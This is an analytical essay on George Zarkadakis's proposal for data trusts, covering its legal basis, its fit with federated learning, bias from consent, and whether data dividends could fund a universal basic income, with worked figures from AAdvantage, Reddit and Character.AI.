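# George Zarkadakis on data trusts and data ownership as a basis for better AI

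## What Zarkadakis proposes and where the idea came from

A data trust is an independent organisation that manages data, or rights over data, for the people who provide it. It owes them a fiduciary duty, which means it must by law put their interests before its own and before those of outsiders. George Zarkadakis, a Greek-born writer and management consultant, argued in 2020 that data trusts should act as intermediaries between citizens and the companies and governments that build artificial intelligence (AI). Most modern AI systems learn from examples, many of which are records of what people buy, where they travel or how they fall ill. Zarkadakis wants the law to recognise citizens as owners of such data, probably jointly, and trusts to bargain over its use on their behalf.

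Zarkadakis holds a doctorate in AI in medicine from City University, London, and has worked for more than 25 years in consulting, media and technology start-ups. According to the Atlantic Council's profile *George Zarkadakis*, he led Willis Towers Watson's British consulting practice on the future of work and the effects of AI on business and society. He also founded a popular science magazine in Southeast Europe and wrote novels, poetry and plays, and France knighted him for his work on citizen engagement with science. His consulting work is directly relevant to his case for data trusts, which he expects to soften the loss of secure work to automation.

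Two of his books deal with AI. *In Our Own Image* (2015) covers the history and technology of AI, its links to neurology and consciousness, and what it reveals about human beings. According to Penguin's description, the book's main claim is that a fourth industrial revolution is arriving. *Cyber Republic*, which MIT Press published on 22 September 2020, is about democracy. Its contents list on Penguin Random House's page begins with "Democracy versus Liberalism" and reaches "AI for Good" and "Democratizing the AI Economy" only in the second half. According to Kirkus Reviews (2020), the book opens with the collapse of one of Zarkadakis's businesses after the Greek government accepted the European Union's austerity terms, which Greek citizens had rejected. His complaint that liberal democracy keeps citizens away from government starts from that experience, and he proposes data trusts as one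 of several remedies.

A month after publication, on 22 October 2020, Zarkadakis (2020) set out the proposal in an essay, *How data trusts can democratize the AI economy and accelerate innovation*, for the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where he was a nonresident senior fellow. Harvard Business Review published his article "'Data Trusts' Could Be the Key to Better AI" on 10 November 2020. This account relies on his other writings, which may differ from the article.

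He later went into business with related ideas. Europaforum (2021) lists him as chief technology officer of Cordial, a marketplace for knowledge on "web 3.0", a loose name for online services that run on blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers keep in sync). His next venture was Voxiberate, a company for online citizen deliberation, where he was chief executive. In slides for the company, *Using AI and cryptoeconomics to facilitate citizen deliberations at scale*, Zarkadakis (2022) summarized the history of the web by what users can do: they could read on the early web, can read and write on today's platforms, and would also own on web 3.0.

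### Trusts, providers and consumers

The legal trust is much older than the data trust, and families often use it. Suppose a grandmother sets aside £20,000 for her grandson's education and asks her sister to look after it. The sister controls the money, but she must use it for the boy. If she lends it to her own business on easy terms, the grandson can sue her. The grandmother is the trustor (many lawyers say settlor), the sister is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary. The sister's obligation to the boy is a fiduciary duty.

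The duty is strict, but Lau, Penner and Wong (2019) explain in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts* that a trustee may take proper payment for her work and may be one of the beneficiaries, as long as she is not the only one. She may not take secret or unauthorised profits, such as a bribe from somebody who wants access to the property.

The trustors and beneficiaries of a data trust are largely the same people or organisations, those whose data the trust manages. Zarkadakis calls them data providers. A data consumer is a company, government or researcher that contracts with the trust to use the data. Fiduciary duty matters to Zarkadakis because it obliges the trustees to put the rights and benefits of providers above those of consumers. A company that collects data from its own customers also has legal obligations to them, for instance under data protection law, but unlike the trustees,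 it is free to run its business for its shareholders.

A data cooperative is an organisation that its members own and run to pool and manage their data. Its members rely on their votes and ownership, whereas the beneficiaries of a trust rely on the trustee's duty. Zarkadakis recommends "data trust cooperatives", without separating the two forms. He thinks that professional associations, trade unions, mutually owned companies and smart cities (cities that use sensors and software to run their services) are well placed to set them up for their members.

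### From a blog post to government advice

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence developed the idea of a data trust before Zarkadakis, in conversations with the barrister Jonathan Price in February and March 2015. The term goes back to Lawrence's blog post of 29 May 2016, *Data trusts* (Lawrence, 2016). The post began with a news story about the Royal Free, a London hospital trust that had shared the data of 1.6 million patients with the AI company Google DeepMind on the basis of implied consent. Lawrence saw the medical benefit, but he also saw that clinicians had to weigh their research careers against their patients' interests. He doubted that data protection law could restrain organisations so much larger than the people whose records they held.

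Lawrence proposed adapting existing trust law. People with a disease, their families and sympathetic outsiders could hand some of their rights over their medical data to a trust, perhaps for a limited time. The trustees would have to uphold the conditions for sharing set out in the founding document. Lawrence saw two advantages. Because nobody yet knew the right way to share data, different trusts could try different technologies, contracts and motives, from profit to altruism. A trust with many members would also have enough data to negotiate with large companies. If members could withdraw their data and move it elsewhere, trusts would have to compete for them.

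Lawrence found a precedent in Victorian Britain. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men who owned freehold land, and "land societies" responded by buying large estates and dividing them among their members, which made them voters. Five days after the blog post, he repeated the comparison in a Guardian article, *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (2016), and described existing data-sharing arrangements as closer to "data feudalism" than to data democracy.

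The idea reached government the following year, when Hall and Pesenti (2017), in *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, an independent review published on 15 October, recommended data trusts as a way for organisations that hold data to share it with organisations that can use it to develop AI. Lau and colleagues credit the review with much of the later interest in data trusts, but they call its definition "somewhat coy". Hall and Pesenti wrote of "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework", gave the trustee a role, and added that a data trust is not a legal entity or institution. It is unclear whether they had the grandmother's kind of trust in mind. Their review also dealt with exchanges between organisations, whereas Lawrence wanted to strengthen patients and consumers against large organisations.

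By 2019 some lawyers were arguing that a data trust could not be a trust in the legal sense. A report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded that "trust law is not an appropriate legal structure for data trusts", because trustees must serve the beneficiaries and not the wider public, and because companies would be reluctant to act as trustees if they could not profit. Lau and colleagues reject both reasons. A charitable trust can serve the public, and useful research counts as a charitable purpose. A company acting as trustee can also be a beneficiary, as long as the trust has others. These replies are convincing as law, but the charitable route would not suit Zarkadakis well. He wants trusts to pay the people whose data they hold, and no individual beneficiary has a private right to a charitable trust's property.

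Zarkadakis defines a data trust as an independent organisation that has a fiduciary duty to individuals, as in Lawrence's proposal, and brokers data between companies, as in the 2017 review. He and Lawrence came to differ on data ownership. In 2016 Lawrence still spoke of respecting "some form of data ownership rights", though he noted that a group photograph or a genetic sample also reveals information about people who never agreed to share it. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, called data ownership "both unlikely and inadequate" as an answer to the vulnerability of the people the data describes. Zarkadakis, by contrast, asked legislators in 2020 to enshrine data ownership in law.

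### Three problems for one institution

Zarkadakis begins his Atlantic Council essay with a forecast that AI will add at least $13 trillion to world output by 2030, then names three obstacles to a good result.

One problem is unequal access to data. AI developers need large amounts of good data, and some organisations have far more than others, so the gap between "data-rich" and "data-poor" keeps widening. Privacy law makes the gap hard to close, because a company can hardly share personal data with another company without breaking the law or paying heavily for compliance. Zarkadakis calls this the "privacy versus utility dilemma". Personal data is most useful when it is raw and combined, but that is also when it exposes people most.

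Zarkadakis thinks that liberal democracies' commitment to protecting their citizens' privacy puts them at a disadvantage against authoritarian states, which he describes as free to gather and use sensitive personal data for AI without legal or ethical barriers. For example, he writes that China has half of the world's smart cities, while fear of surveillance holds such projects back in democracies. Readers who liked the rest of his programme have objected to this argument. The blog post *A bold vision to integrate our cyber-structures with new democratic innovations* welcomes his ideas about citizen participation but criticises him for enlisting them in a confrontation with China. It cites the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who has warned of tendencies towards control through data in both West and East. The objection is fair, because a trust that protects people from corporate surveillance would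 be worth having even without a rival state, and the geopolitical argument mainly makes the case more urgent.

The remaining problem is work, which Zarkadakis expects to become intermittent and uncertain for most citizens, along with their income, as AI automates cognitive tasks the way earlier machines automated manual ones. *Cyber Republic* gives the example, which Kirkus Reviews repeats, of a leading bank that replaced 500 traders with computers and three members of staff. In the book he also suggests that an economy under AI might do better under communism than under capitalism, because people in communist states would have social protection while those in democracies would face "poverty and destitution". He does not recommend communism, but wants democracies to find another way to share the gains. In the essay he proposes that data trusts charge for data and pass money back to providers,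 as a contribution to a universal basic income, a regular flat payment to every person.

The problems affect different people, and a single institution may struggle to solve them all. A small company that lacks data needs it to be cheap, while a citizen who has lost steady work gains more when it is expensive. Trustees owe their fiduciary duty to the citizen, so if they did their job well, they might set a price that the small company could not pay. The large firms that Zarkadakis wants to challenge would be best able to afford it. Trustees could charge small firms less, but only if they could show that the discount served the people who provide the data.

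### Data trusts within *Cyber Republic*

On his own blog Zarkadakis condensed the book into seven propositions, which *A bold vision to integrate our cyber-structures with new democratic innovations* reproduces. In substance they are:

- Society should embrace the automation of work, as long as it democratises the creation of wealth in the digital economy.
- AI systems should return to their "cybernetic roots": they should have less autonomy and a closer connection with human goals and human society.
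- Citizen assemblies, in which ordinary people learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations, should become a new institution of liberal democracy at local, national and international level.
- Blockchains and the economic incentives that people can build on them should change the business model of digital platforms, so that the AI economy includes more people.
- Data property rights, meaning legal ownership of data, are key to democratising the AI economy.
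- Democratic cities and countries should adopt data trusts, which would protect those property rights and civil liberties, return money to citizens and allow innovation in AI.
- Web 3.0 technologies can put into practice the ideas of Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, both for the natural environment and for data and knowledge.

Zarkadakis welcomes automation only conditionally, and he relies largely on data property rights and data trusts to meet the condition. Ownership would give citizens a claim on the wealth that AI produces, and the trust would enforce the claim and collect the money. However, the trust depends less on ownership than the list suggests. A trust can manage rights over data that fall short of ownership, such as the right to consent to a use or refuse it, which is roughly the approach Delacroix and Lawrence took.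 If legislators never grant data property rights, Zarkadakis loses an important part of his economic argument, but data trusts may still be possible.

The book and the essay differ slightly on who should act. The book addresses its proposition about data trusts to cities and countries. In the essay, Zarkadakis also turns to unions, professional associations and companies, and asks government mainly for laws on property and trading. A trust created by a state would have a quite different relation to power from one created by a union, even if both had the same duty written into their constitutions.

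The proposition about less autonomous AI is less closely tied to data ownership. Zarkadakis invokes the name of cybernetics, a field that developed in the 1940s around the study of feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting someone has chosen, and corrects the difference. On that model, a machine works in a feedback loop with people and serves their purposes. In Penguin's description of *Cyber Republic*, intelligent machines collaborate with humans on "the human goals of inclusivity and equality". Zarkadakis gave a more practical example in an interview with the journalist Alan Boyle for Cosmic Log, *How technology can keep democracy from dying* (2020). Social media companies use powerful algorithms to sell advertising, with political polarisation as collateral damage, and he argued that engineers could use the same technology to build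 algorithms with different goals.

Data trusts could only partly help with this. Trustees can refuse data to a company whose purposes would harm their members, or attach conditions to its use. But the company still chooses what its system optimises for and how much the system does without human approval. It may also have other sources of data.

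## How a data trust is meant to improve AI

Zarkadakis expects a data trust to improve AI by letting developers train on data they cannot access today. In his Atlantic Council essay, he imagines a trust that brokers access to patients' records, genetic data and health insurance data for companies that want to combine them in new products. He describes this example in only one sentence, but his list of a trust's duties and the usual practice in medical research make it fairly clear how such a trust would run.

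### The health example, step by step

Suppose a company wants to predict which people with diabetes will develop kidney disease. It needs their blood tests from a hospital, their genomes from a laboratory, and an insurer's records of the treatment they had elsewhere.

The trust first obtains the records, or control over access to them, and builds no products of its own. In a later article, *How selling our personal data can fund universal basic income*, Zarkadakis (2021) presents this separation of collecting data from processing it as what opens AI to start-ups with little capital.

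A data trust would also change how patients consent to the use of their data. At present they usually decide study by study and, as Delacroix and Lawrence point out, often just when they are facing the diagnosis of a serious disease. The terms differ between studies, so researchers struggle to pool the data even when patients would have been happy to share them widely. A member of a trust could choose the terms earlier, in good health, and leave the trustees to apply them to each request.

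The trust then de-identifies the records by removing names, addresses and other obvious identifiers. It must still be able to link a blood test, a genome and an insurance claim to the same woman, so it would replace her name with a code and store the key securely. Her genome is harder to disguise because it is unique to her and reveals things about her relatives. Delacroix and Lawrence mention that police have solved old cases by matching crime-scene DNA to that of the suspect's relatives, who had uploaded their own DNA to genealogy databases.

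The company now applies for access, states its purpose and pays a fee. A sensible contract would forbid other uses and any attempt to identify the patients. It would also have to specify whether the company receives a copy, a copy under a licence that expires, or temporary access to a single copy that never leaves the trust. Van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022) raise this question in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?* If the trust hands over copies, it has only the contract to rely on afterwards.

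Finally, the company trains its model and keeps it. If the woman leaves the trust a year later, the trustees can refuse further access to her records, but her data have already influenced the model, and removing that influence usually means retraining it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also lets researchers refuse an erasure request that would seriously impair their research.

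Zarkadakis overstates the case when he says that trusts solve the "privacy versus utility dilemma". A patient's exact date of birth and postcode help to predict disease, but they also help to identify the patient. A decade of birth and a region are safer but less informative. A trust would still have to choose between the two, but the person choosing would have a legal duty to the patient.

### Minimal viable coalitions and federated learning

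Zarkadakis wants to start small, with what he calls minimal viable coalitions, in which a few data providers and consumers set up a trust to solve one problem of commercial and social value. He advises them to examine the legal barriers to sharing and to write inclusion and ethics into the coalition's constitution. Three institutions can agree on terms much faster than a whole health service, but it is less certain that they can keep paying for the arrangement. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) found that most data-sharing initiatives in Europe still depended on temporary public funding, and that few had become financially viable despite large public investment. Not all of these initiatives are trusts or minimal viable coalitions, but they face the same costs of agreeing on terms and running a secure exchange.

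He also recommends federated learning, in which the model travels and the data stay where they are. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every participant. Each participant trains it on local records and returns the adjusted parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The coordinator averages them, sends out the result, and repeats the cycle until the model stops improving. In the standard method larger datasets count for more:

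new parameter = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here nₖ is the number of records at participant k, n is the total, and wₖ is the value that participant k's training produced. If training produces 0.50 at a hospital with 8,000 patients and 0.30 at one with 2,000, the shared value becomes 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46, and neither hospital has seen the other's patient records.

This is useful to banks because each sees only part of a fraud. The University of Luxembourg's security research centre, SnT (2025), describes a doctoral project on letting financial institutions train fraud-detection models together without exchanging sensitive data. Writing in *Apheris*, Nurton (2022) quotes the head of legal at Apheris, a Berlin start-up that sells the technology, as saying that the results are "as good as if you had all the data on your own servers". That may be true when the participants have similar records,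 but such results are harder to achieve when their patients or their ways of recording data differ.

The health example is harder still, because the hospital, the laboratory and the insurer hold different kinds of record about the same people. Somebody must match the patients across all three before training can begin, and the training needs a more complicated method than simple averaging, which works when each participant holds the same kind of record about different people. The parameters can also leak information about the records used in training. So although federated learning reduces how much data a trust has to store, the coalition still needs someone trustworthy to match patients, approve the purposes for which the data is used and check the finished model.

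### The argument and its premises

Zarkadakis does not set out his case formally. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Good AI needs varied, high-quality data.
2. Privacy law and mistrust keep much of that data apart.
3. An organisation with a fiduciary duty to the providers can release it safely.
4. Wider access would let smaller firms compete with the large ones.
5. The trust can also remove bias from the data, which would make the resulting AI fairer.

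The need for data was easy to accept in 2020, but AI has since advanced very quickly without data trusts. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, an essay that the Institute for Progress published in September 2025, Trask and Strahm say they think private data still limit it. The largest training set they could find a figure for was about 180 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen hard drives. The world has digitised an estimated 180 zettabytes, about a billion times as much and far more than the million times in their title. They conclude that AI developers lack access to data and that the world is not running out of it.

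Bytes are a poor measure of what a model can learn, because an hour of security-camera footage can take up more space than thousands of written medical records. Trask and Strahm argue more convincingly about quality, saying that hospitals, banks and manufacturers keep their records accurate because they depend on them. They also have a stake in the answer: OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, presents the essay as its own publication, and the essay recommends a government programme to build such systems.

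A more recent analysis, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), separates three kinds of data shortage: quantity (too little of the data developers already have), quality (too few good examples of the same skills) and coverage (no examples of some skills and knowledge). Forethought argues that limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from training on more text. Progress still kept its pace in 2025 because developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Forethought also expects AI to eventually design learning methods that need far fewer examples.

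Health records mainly fill gaps in what a model's training data covers. A model cannot learn through practice how a particular gene affects kidney disease in people who take a particular drug; somebody has to observe the patients. The premise therefore holds for medicine and other fields where the facts are in private records, but it is weaker for general-purpose models, which have improved by other means.

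### Why the data stay apart

In *Legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, blamed repeated breaches and sharing scandals for "tenuous" public trust in data sharing. It added that the dominance of a few technology companies adds to public worry and impedes access to data in the public interest. An independent trustee could help with this. As van der Sloot and Keymolen put it, a patient who does not trust a technology company may trust an intermediary to deal with it.

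Companies also withhold data to protect themselves from competition. Bernal, in *Private sector trust in data sharing*, gives the example of a firm that fears its data will leak to competitors. Trask and Strahm trace the problem to copying, because whoever sells a dataset sells a copy, and each buyer can then compete with the seller. They note that the largest technology companies tend not to sell their data at all, because keeping it scarce protects their business. Houser and Bagby argue in *The Data Trust Solution to Data Sharing Problems* (2023) that such hoarding shuts out smaller firms, universities and charities. Zarkadakis says little about this problem. A company that profits from keeping its data to itself will not hand it to a trust just because the trustee is honest.

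Delacroix and Lawrence propose a way around reluctant companies, in which people pool their legal rights over data and trustees exercise those rights for them. The GDPR gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to have it erased in some cases, and to move data they gave one service to another, which is called portability. Few people use these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations reported never having received a request for access, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years. A trust acting for a million customers could demand their data from a company, pass it to a more deserving developer, and threaten to withdraw the data if the company misbehaved.

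Delacroix and Lawrence want many such trusts with different aims, and members who can move between them, as Lawrence did in 2016. For this to work, founding a trust must be easy, the data must be secure, and members must be able to move their data and have it erased. The law falls short on the last two points. The right to portability covers data a person has provided, actively or passively, but not data a company has inferred, such as a credit score, and it applies only where the company relies on consent or a contract. Companies also have a month to answer a request for access, but Delacroix and Lawrence think an efficient exchange might need an answer within milliseconds.

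Zarkadakis's trust is mainly a broker between willing organisations. The other proposal is closer to a trade union for data, and it would deal better with data hoarding.

### Whether anyone can hold data on trust

All this assumes that a data trust is legally possible. The report for the Open Data Institute denied this on the further ground that "data is not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense". A trustee has to hold something for the beneficiaries, and if data are not property, there seems to be nothing to hold.

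The trust lawyer Ben McFarlane answered in Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (2019) that "property" means different things in different legal questions. A solicitor who keeps clients' money in a bank account has only a personal right to payment from the bank, not ownership of particular coins or notes. English courts readily treat that right as held on trust for the clients. The useful question is therefore which right the trustee holds, and a contractual right of access to a database would be enough. Delacroix and Lawrence give the same reply and conclude that their proposal does not depend on whether data are property.

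The reply is persuasive, but it leaves open whether people can in practice transfer their GDPR rights to a trustee, which McFarlane calls "a big 'if'". Delacroix and Lawrence found in 2019 that the regulation lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but not to exercise their rights of access, portability or erasure. They thought national legislators could add these rights without breaching EU law. Zarkadakis would also need legislation, but an amendment of this kind would be a much smaller change than the general property right in data that he wants.

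American law seems less favorable to data trusts. According to Marinotti, it does not allow general data trusts, partly because "data" covers things as different as trade secrets, computer files and personal information, and nobody has settled which of them can be trust property. He adds that if legislation is necessary, data trusts must compete with every other reform legislators could pass. Houser and Bagby avoid the problem by building their data trust from bundles of contracts, with an independent fiduciary as intermediary. This is probably easier to set up but may offer less protection. Delacroix and Lawrence stress that a court can supervise a trustee and intervene, and that in a dispute the trustee must prove loyal and prudent conduct. They doubt that contracts can easily reproduce these safeguards.

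Huq (2021), in *The Public Trust in Data*, suggests another American route, the public trust doctrine, under which courts have developed rules for managing commonly held property. He argues that personal data resemble the assets that public trusts have long managed, and notes that municipalities in the United States, Canada and Europe have begun to experiment with limited versions. Such a trust would serve the public as a whole, so would not owe each data provider the personal loyalty Zarkadakis has in mind.

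### Whom the trustee serves

Even a valid trust needs a clear set of beneficiaries, and minimal viable coalitions make it unclear who they are. In the health example, the insurer is a provider because it supplies claims data, but it may also want to be a consumer and use the combined data to set premiums. The trustee owes loyalty to both the insurer, as a provider, and the patients, but as a consumer the insurer may want to know which patients carry a gene linked to high medical costs.

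Trustees often have to be fair to beneficiaries who disagree, but here one beneficiary wants to use the trust's property against another. Delacroix and Lawrence saw a similar conflict in the law professor Jack Balkin's proposal to place fiduciary duties on technology companies themselves, which they rejected. They argued that a company that must make money from data for its shareholders cannot also give undivided loyalty to the people the data describe, just as a doctor who profits from the drugs she prescribes cannot give it to her patients. The same reasoning suggests that companies should have no say in choosing the trustees, and that a coalition should treat them only as consumers wherever personal data are involved. Zarkadakis does not set these limits, so "fiduciary duty to the providers" could come to mean a duty to the companies that supplied the largest databases.

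Van der Sloot and Keymolen expect companies to try to influence data trusts by placing allies on their boards or advertising the trusts they prefer. They reason that trusts may lead to more processing of personal data, which companies want. Zarkadakis would not see more processing as a defect, since he wants to release data for AI, but it matters a great deal to someone who joins a trust to be left alone.

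Some of their other criticisms apply to any large database. Consumers may break the agreement after the data leave the trust, and harm can follow even if they honor it, for example when a model discriminates in ways nobody foresaw. A store of many people's records also attracts hackers. Federated learning lowers the risk of hacking because it needs no central store.

Two of their points are more specific to trusts. A trust cannot negotiate separately for each member, so it has to sort members into groups and compromise, which gets harder as the membership becomes more varied. Trustees can know what people with one disease want, but they can hardly know this for a whole city. Trusts may also prefer to release only aggregated data, such as averages for a district. This protects privacy, but once the data is aggregated enough, it is no longer personal data, and members can't use their GDPR rights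 to object to what a company does with it.

Van der Sloot and Keymolen found no substantial barrier to data trusts in the GDPR, which worries them because almost anyone could start one. They ask whether Google or a foreign company should be free to do so, and whether some purposes should be off limits even if the members agree to them. They also leave open whether society should want data trusts at all. Their criticisms imply that a fiduciary can release data safely only if there are rules about founders, boards and purposes, which did not exist when they wrote in 2022.

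### Whether smaller firms would catch up

If a trust did release good data, small firms would benefit, but they might gain less than Zarkadakis hopes, because large firms have advantages that a shared dataset does not remove. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026), a working paper from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, distinguishes between the data a firm has, its control over other people's access to data, and the new data its products generate every day. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 services. Their searches and clicks help it improve its models, better models attract more use, and more use produces more data. A start-up that licenses a medical database from a trust does not get this feedback loop.

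Radsch also reviewed public information about AI developers' licences with publishers and other content owners, and found that few were exclusive. Reddit, for example, made deals worth $60 million with both Google and OpenAI. Radsch infers that access to other organisations' data is unlikely to decide who dominates, as long as it stays non-exclusive. Radsch also cites scholars who doubt that even the feedback loops lead to dominance, since firms can often find substitutes for a rival's data. On either view, opening up more datasets would do little by itself to change who dominates general-purpose AI.

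A trust could still help small firms with legal risk. Microsoft and Google can promise to protect their business customers against copyright claims over AI products, but Radsch points out that smaller developers cannot afford to. Data with documented consent and clear terms would reduce a small firm's legal uncertainty. The benefit would be greatest in fields such as medicine, where hospitals rather than search engines produce the crucial data.

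### Bias, and the people who say no

Zarkadakis lists "removing data bias" among a trust's duties, along with obtaining consent and de-identifying the data. He does not explain how a trust would remove bias, and the three duties interfere with one another.

Consent can create bias, because the people who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. For example, a city might have two groups of equal size and a disease that affects 10% of group A and 20% of group B, so the true rate is 15%. If 80% of group A joins the data trust but only 40% of group B does, perhaps because B has had worse experiences with the authorities, two-thirds of the members come from A. The disease rate in the trust's records is then 13.3%, and a model that uses those records is trained on too few cases from the group most at risk.

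The trust can correct this by counting each member from group B twice, which brings the estimate back to 15%. To do so, it must know who belongs to which group, and de-identification may remove that sensitive detail. The correction also assumes that the members from group B resemble the people in B who refused. If sick people in B are more reluctant to join, so that only 12% of B's members have the disease, the rate in the records is 10.7%, and the correction raises it only to 11%, far below the true 15%. The trustees could not detect this mistake from the trust's own records. They would need outside information, such as a survey that reached people who had refused.

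Bias can also enter the data before anyone gives consent. If doctors have long overlooked a disease in women, the records will show too few women with it, no matter how many women join the trust. The trust could pay for new examinations or warn data consumers about the gap, but it cannot recover the missing diagnoses from the existing records.

Choice among many trusts might make the problem worse. Members would sort themselves by wealth, health and attitude to risk, so each trust would represent a different part of the population. Delacroix and Lawrence value that diversity because it lets people act on their own preferences, but a developer of medical AI would have to combine data from several trusts to get a balanced sample. They allow for one remedy, a rule requiring every trust to share certain health data in all cases. The rule would add data from people who would otherwise refuse to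 share it, by removing their right to refuse.

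## Owning data together and paying citizens for it

In his Atlantic Council essay, Zarkadakis calls data property rights "a fundamental building block of the AI economy". As he sees it, people give their data to technology companies in exchange for free services, and a handful of companies keep the money. If citizens owned the data, companies would have to pay for it as they pay for electricity or office space. He also wants rules letting people trade datasets as assets and use them to raise money.

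Such a right would be new in English law. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a 2014 judgment about a database of subscribers, in which Lord Justice Floyd said that the law treats the physical medium and the rights in information as property, but never the information itself. Legislators could create the right by statute, as they did with copyright, which exists even though no one owns the underlying idea.

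Zarkadakis leans towards mutual ownership because, he argues, data become valuable when combined with other data. Suppose a developer would pay $1 million for the blood tests of a million people with diabetes, $1 million for their genomes, and $5 million for both sets matched person by person. The extra $3 million comes from matching the two sets.

The same is true of the individual patients. If one woman withdraws her records, the model predicts kidney disease just as well, so the developer has no reason to pay her. The developer could say the same to each of the other 999,999 patients, although it would have no model without them. A mutual owner could charge for the whole collection, which is a good reason for joint ownership. But if the developer can get similar records from another million patients elsewhere, the trust has as little bargaining power as the woman.

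It is also unclear who the joint owners should be. Delacroix and Lawrence describe a scheme by the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, in which customers and companies share ownership of data such as browsing records. The customer could exclude every company, while the company could exclude its competitors but not the customer. The company would have a stronger claim to heavily processed data, such as credit scores. Zarkadakis wants citizens to share ownership with one another and does not discuss what claim the company that recorded the data might have.

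### A dividend for every citizen

In a 2021 Fortune article, Zarkadakis uses joint ownership to answer the familiar question of who would pay for UBI. He mentions research by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, on a plan that would give each American $1,350 a month at no net cost to the budget. The plan would abolish almost all welfare programmes and leave millions of the poorest people worse off.

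His "citizen data trust" would instead charge for access to data and pay out the fees as dividends. In the earlier essay, he argued that this would fund a basic income without raising taxes, borrowing more, or making people more dependent on the welfare state. He also cares about dignity, since people who lose their work often lose self-respect, and he sees the value of their data as a sign that they still contribute.

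A UBI, however, goes to everybody, while a data dividend goes to people who provide data. The trust could make the income universal by also paying people who refuse to share, but they would then have less reason to join.

The larger problem is the amount. Zarkadakis imagines a smart city whose trust holds dozens of datasets, including health records, travel habits and environmental data. With every citizen as a shareholder, he writes, dividends could come to "thousands of dollars of income per month". He does not show how he reached this figure. Taking $2,000 a month as a modest reading, a city of one million people would need:

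$2,000 × 12 × 1,000,000 = $24 billion a year

The city would have to earn $24 billion a year, which is the valuation Zarkadakis quotes in the article for the whole of AAdvantage, American Airlines' loyalty programme. At an illustrative return of 5% a year, it would need data worth $480 billion, or $480,000 per resident. Paying the same income to all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost about $8.2 trillion a year. That is well over half of the $13 trillion that AI will add to world output by 2030, according to the forecast he cites.

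### What the airline's members would get

The only real valuation Zarkadakis offers is of AAdvantage, which raises the question of what its members would receive if they owned it. *Some interesting AAdvantage loyalty program statistics*, a forum post summarising the airline's 2021 presentation to investors, gives more than 115 million members, of whom 23 million were active in 2019. That year the programme took in $5.9 billion from issuing miles and had $2.6 billion in costs.

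The table applies the 5% return to the $24 billion valuation and to both ends of the $18 billion to $30 billion range in his earlier essay. The last row shows a more generous case, in which members receive the entire $3.3 billion left from the income on miles in 2019.

| What members receive | Total a year | Per member | Per active member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of $18 billion | $0.9 billion | $8 | $39 |
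| 5% of $24 billion | $1.2 billion | $10 | $52 |
| 5% of $30 billion | $1.5 billion | $13 | $65 |
| All income from miles after costs, 2019 | $3.3 billion | $29 | $143 |

Even the highest figure, $143 a year for an active member, is only about $12 a month. A city that combined many datasets might earn more per person than an airline does, but it would have to earn about 170 times as much to pay each person $2,000 a month.

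The comparison also overstates what the city could earn from data, because most of the airline's money does not come from data. Zarkadakis calls the programme "effectively a database", and it does contain valuable records of what people buy and where they fly, but its main business is selling miles. A bank buys miles from the airline and gives them to its credit card users, who exchange them for flights. American Airlines (2021) described the collateral for its loan that March as agreements, intellectual property and other assets connected with AAdvantage. American Airlines' *4Q25 FY Financial Results Fact Sheet* lists loyalty income for 2025 under redeemed miles and under the card programme and other partners, and none of these figures is a price for data.

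The pandemic gives some idea of how much the database was worth without the flights. According to EDGE Media Network's *12 Fascinating Facts Revealed About American Airlines AAdvantage Program*, only 14% of members were active in 2020. The airline still had all its records, but the programme's cash flow fell by 38% and the airline sold 78% fewer miles in the last quarter, according to the forum post. Sales of miles to banks and other partners outside the airline business fell by only about 25%, presumably because people kept using their cards. This is not a clean test, because less activity also means less new data. But it suggests that the income depended on flights and card spending, and a city trust would have no flights to offer.

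### What companies have paid for data

AI companies have made some large payments for training material since Zarkadakis wrote. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. At that rate, each resident of the city would need to be paid for the equivalent of eight books a year to receive $2,000 a month. The whole settlement would provide that income to the million residents for about three weeks.

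Books are an imperfect guide to personal data because their authors have copyright, which lets them sue over unauthorised copies. Nobody has a comparable right in the fact that they took a bus on Tuesday. The payment was also compensation for past copying and reflected the damages a court might have imposed, rather than the ordinary price of a licence. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, and the settlement concerned the pirated copies. Developers may also want a particular book, but they rarely want a particular person's travel records.

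Licences for online conversation are a closer comparison. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year under one such deal. If Reddit shared that among 100 million users, each would get 60 cents a year.

Character.AI, a bankrupt company with an app where people talk to AI characters, auctioned its platform in December 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) puts the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million. The platform has more than 21 million accounts in the United States, or about 19 million without the accounts of minors, which the sale excludes. The bid comes to about $1.70 for each of those 19 million accounts, and less if one also counts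 accounts abroad.

The buyer also gets the brand, the apps and the AI models, so the conversations alone would sell for even less. A bankruptcy sale amid lawsuits is likely to produce a low price, and a trust with time to negotiate would get a better one. But even a hundred times this price would be a one-time payment of $170.

### Objections to ownership

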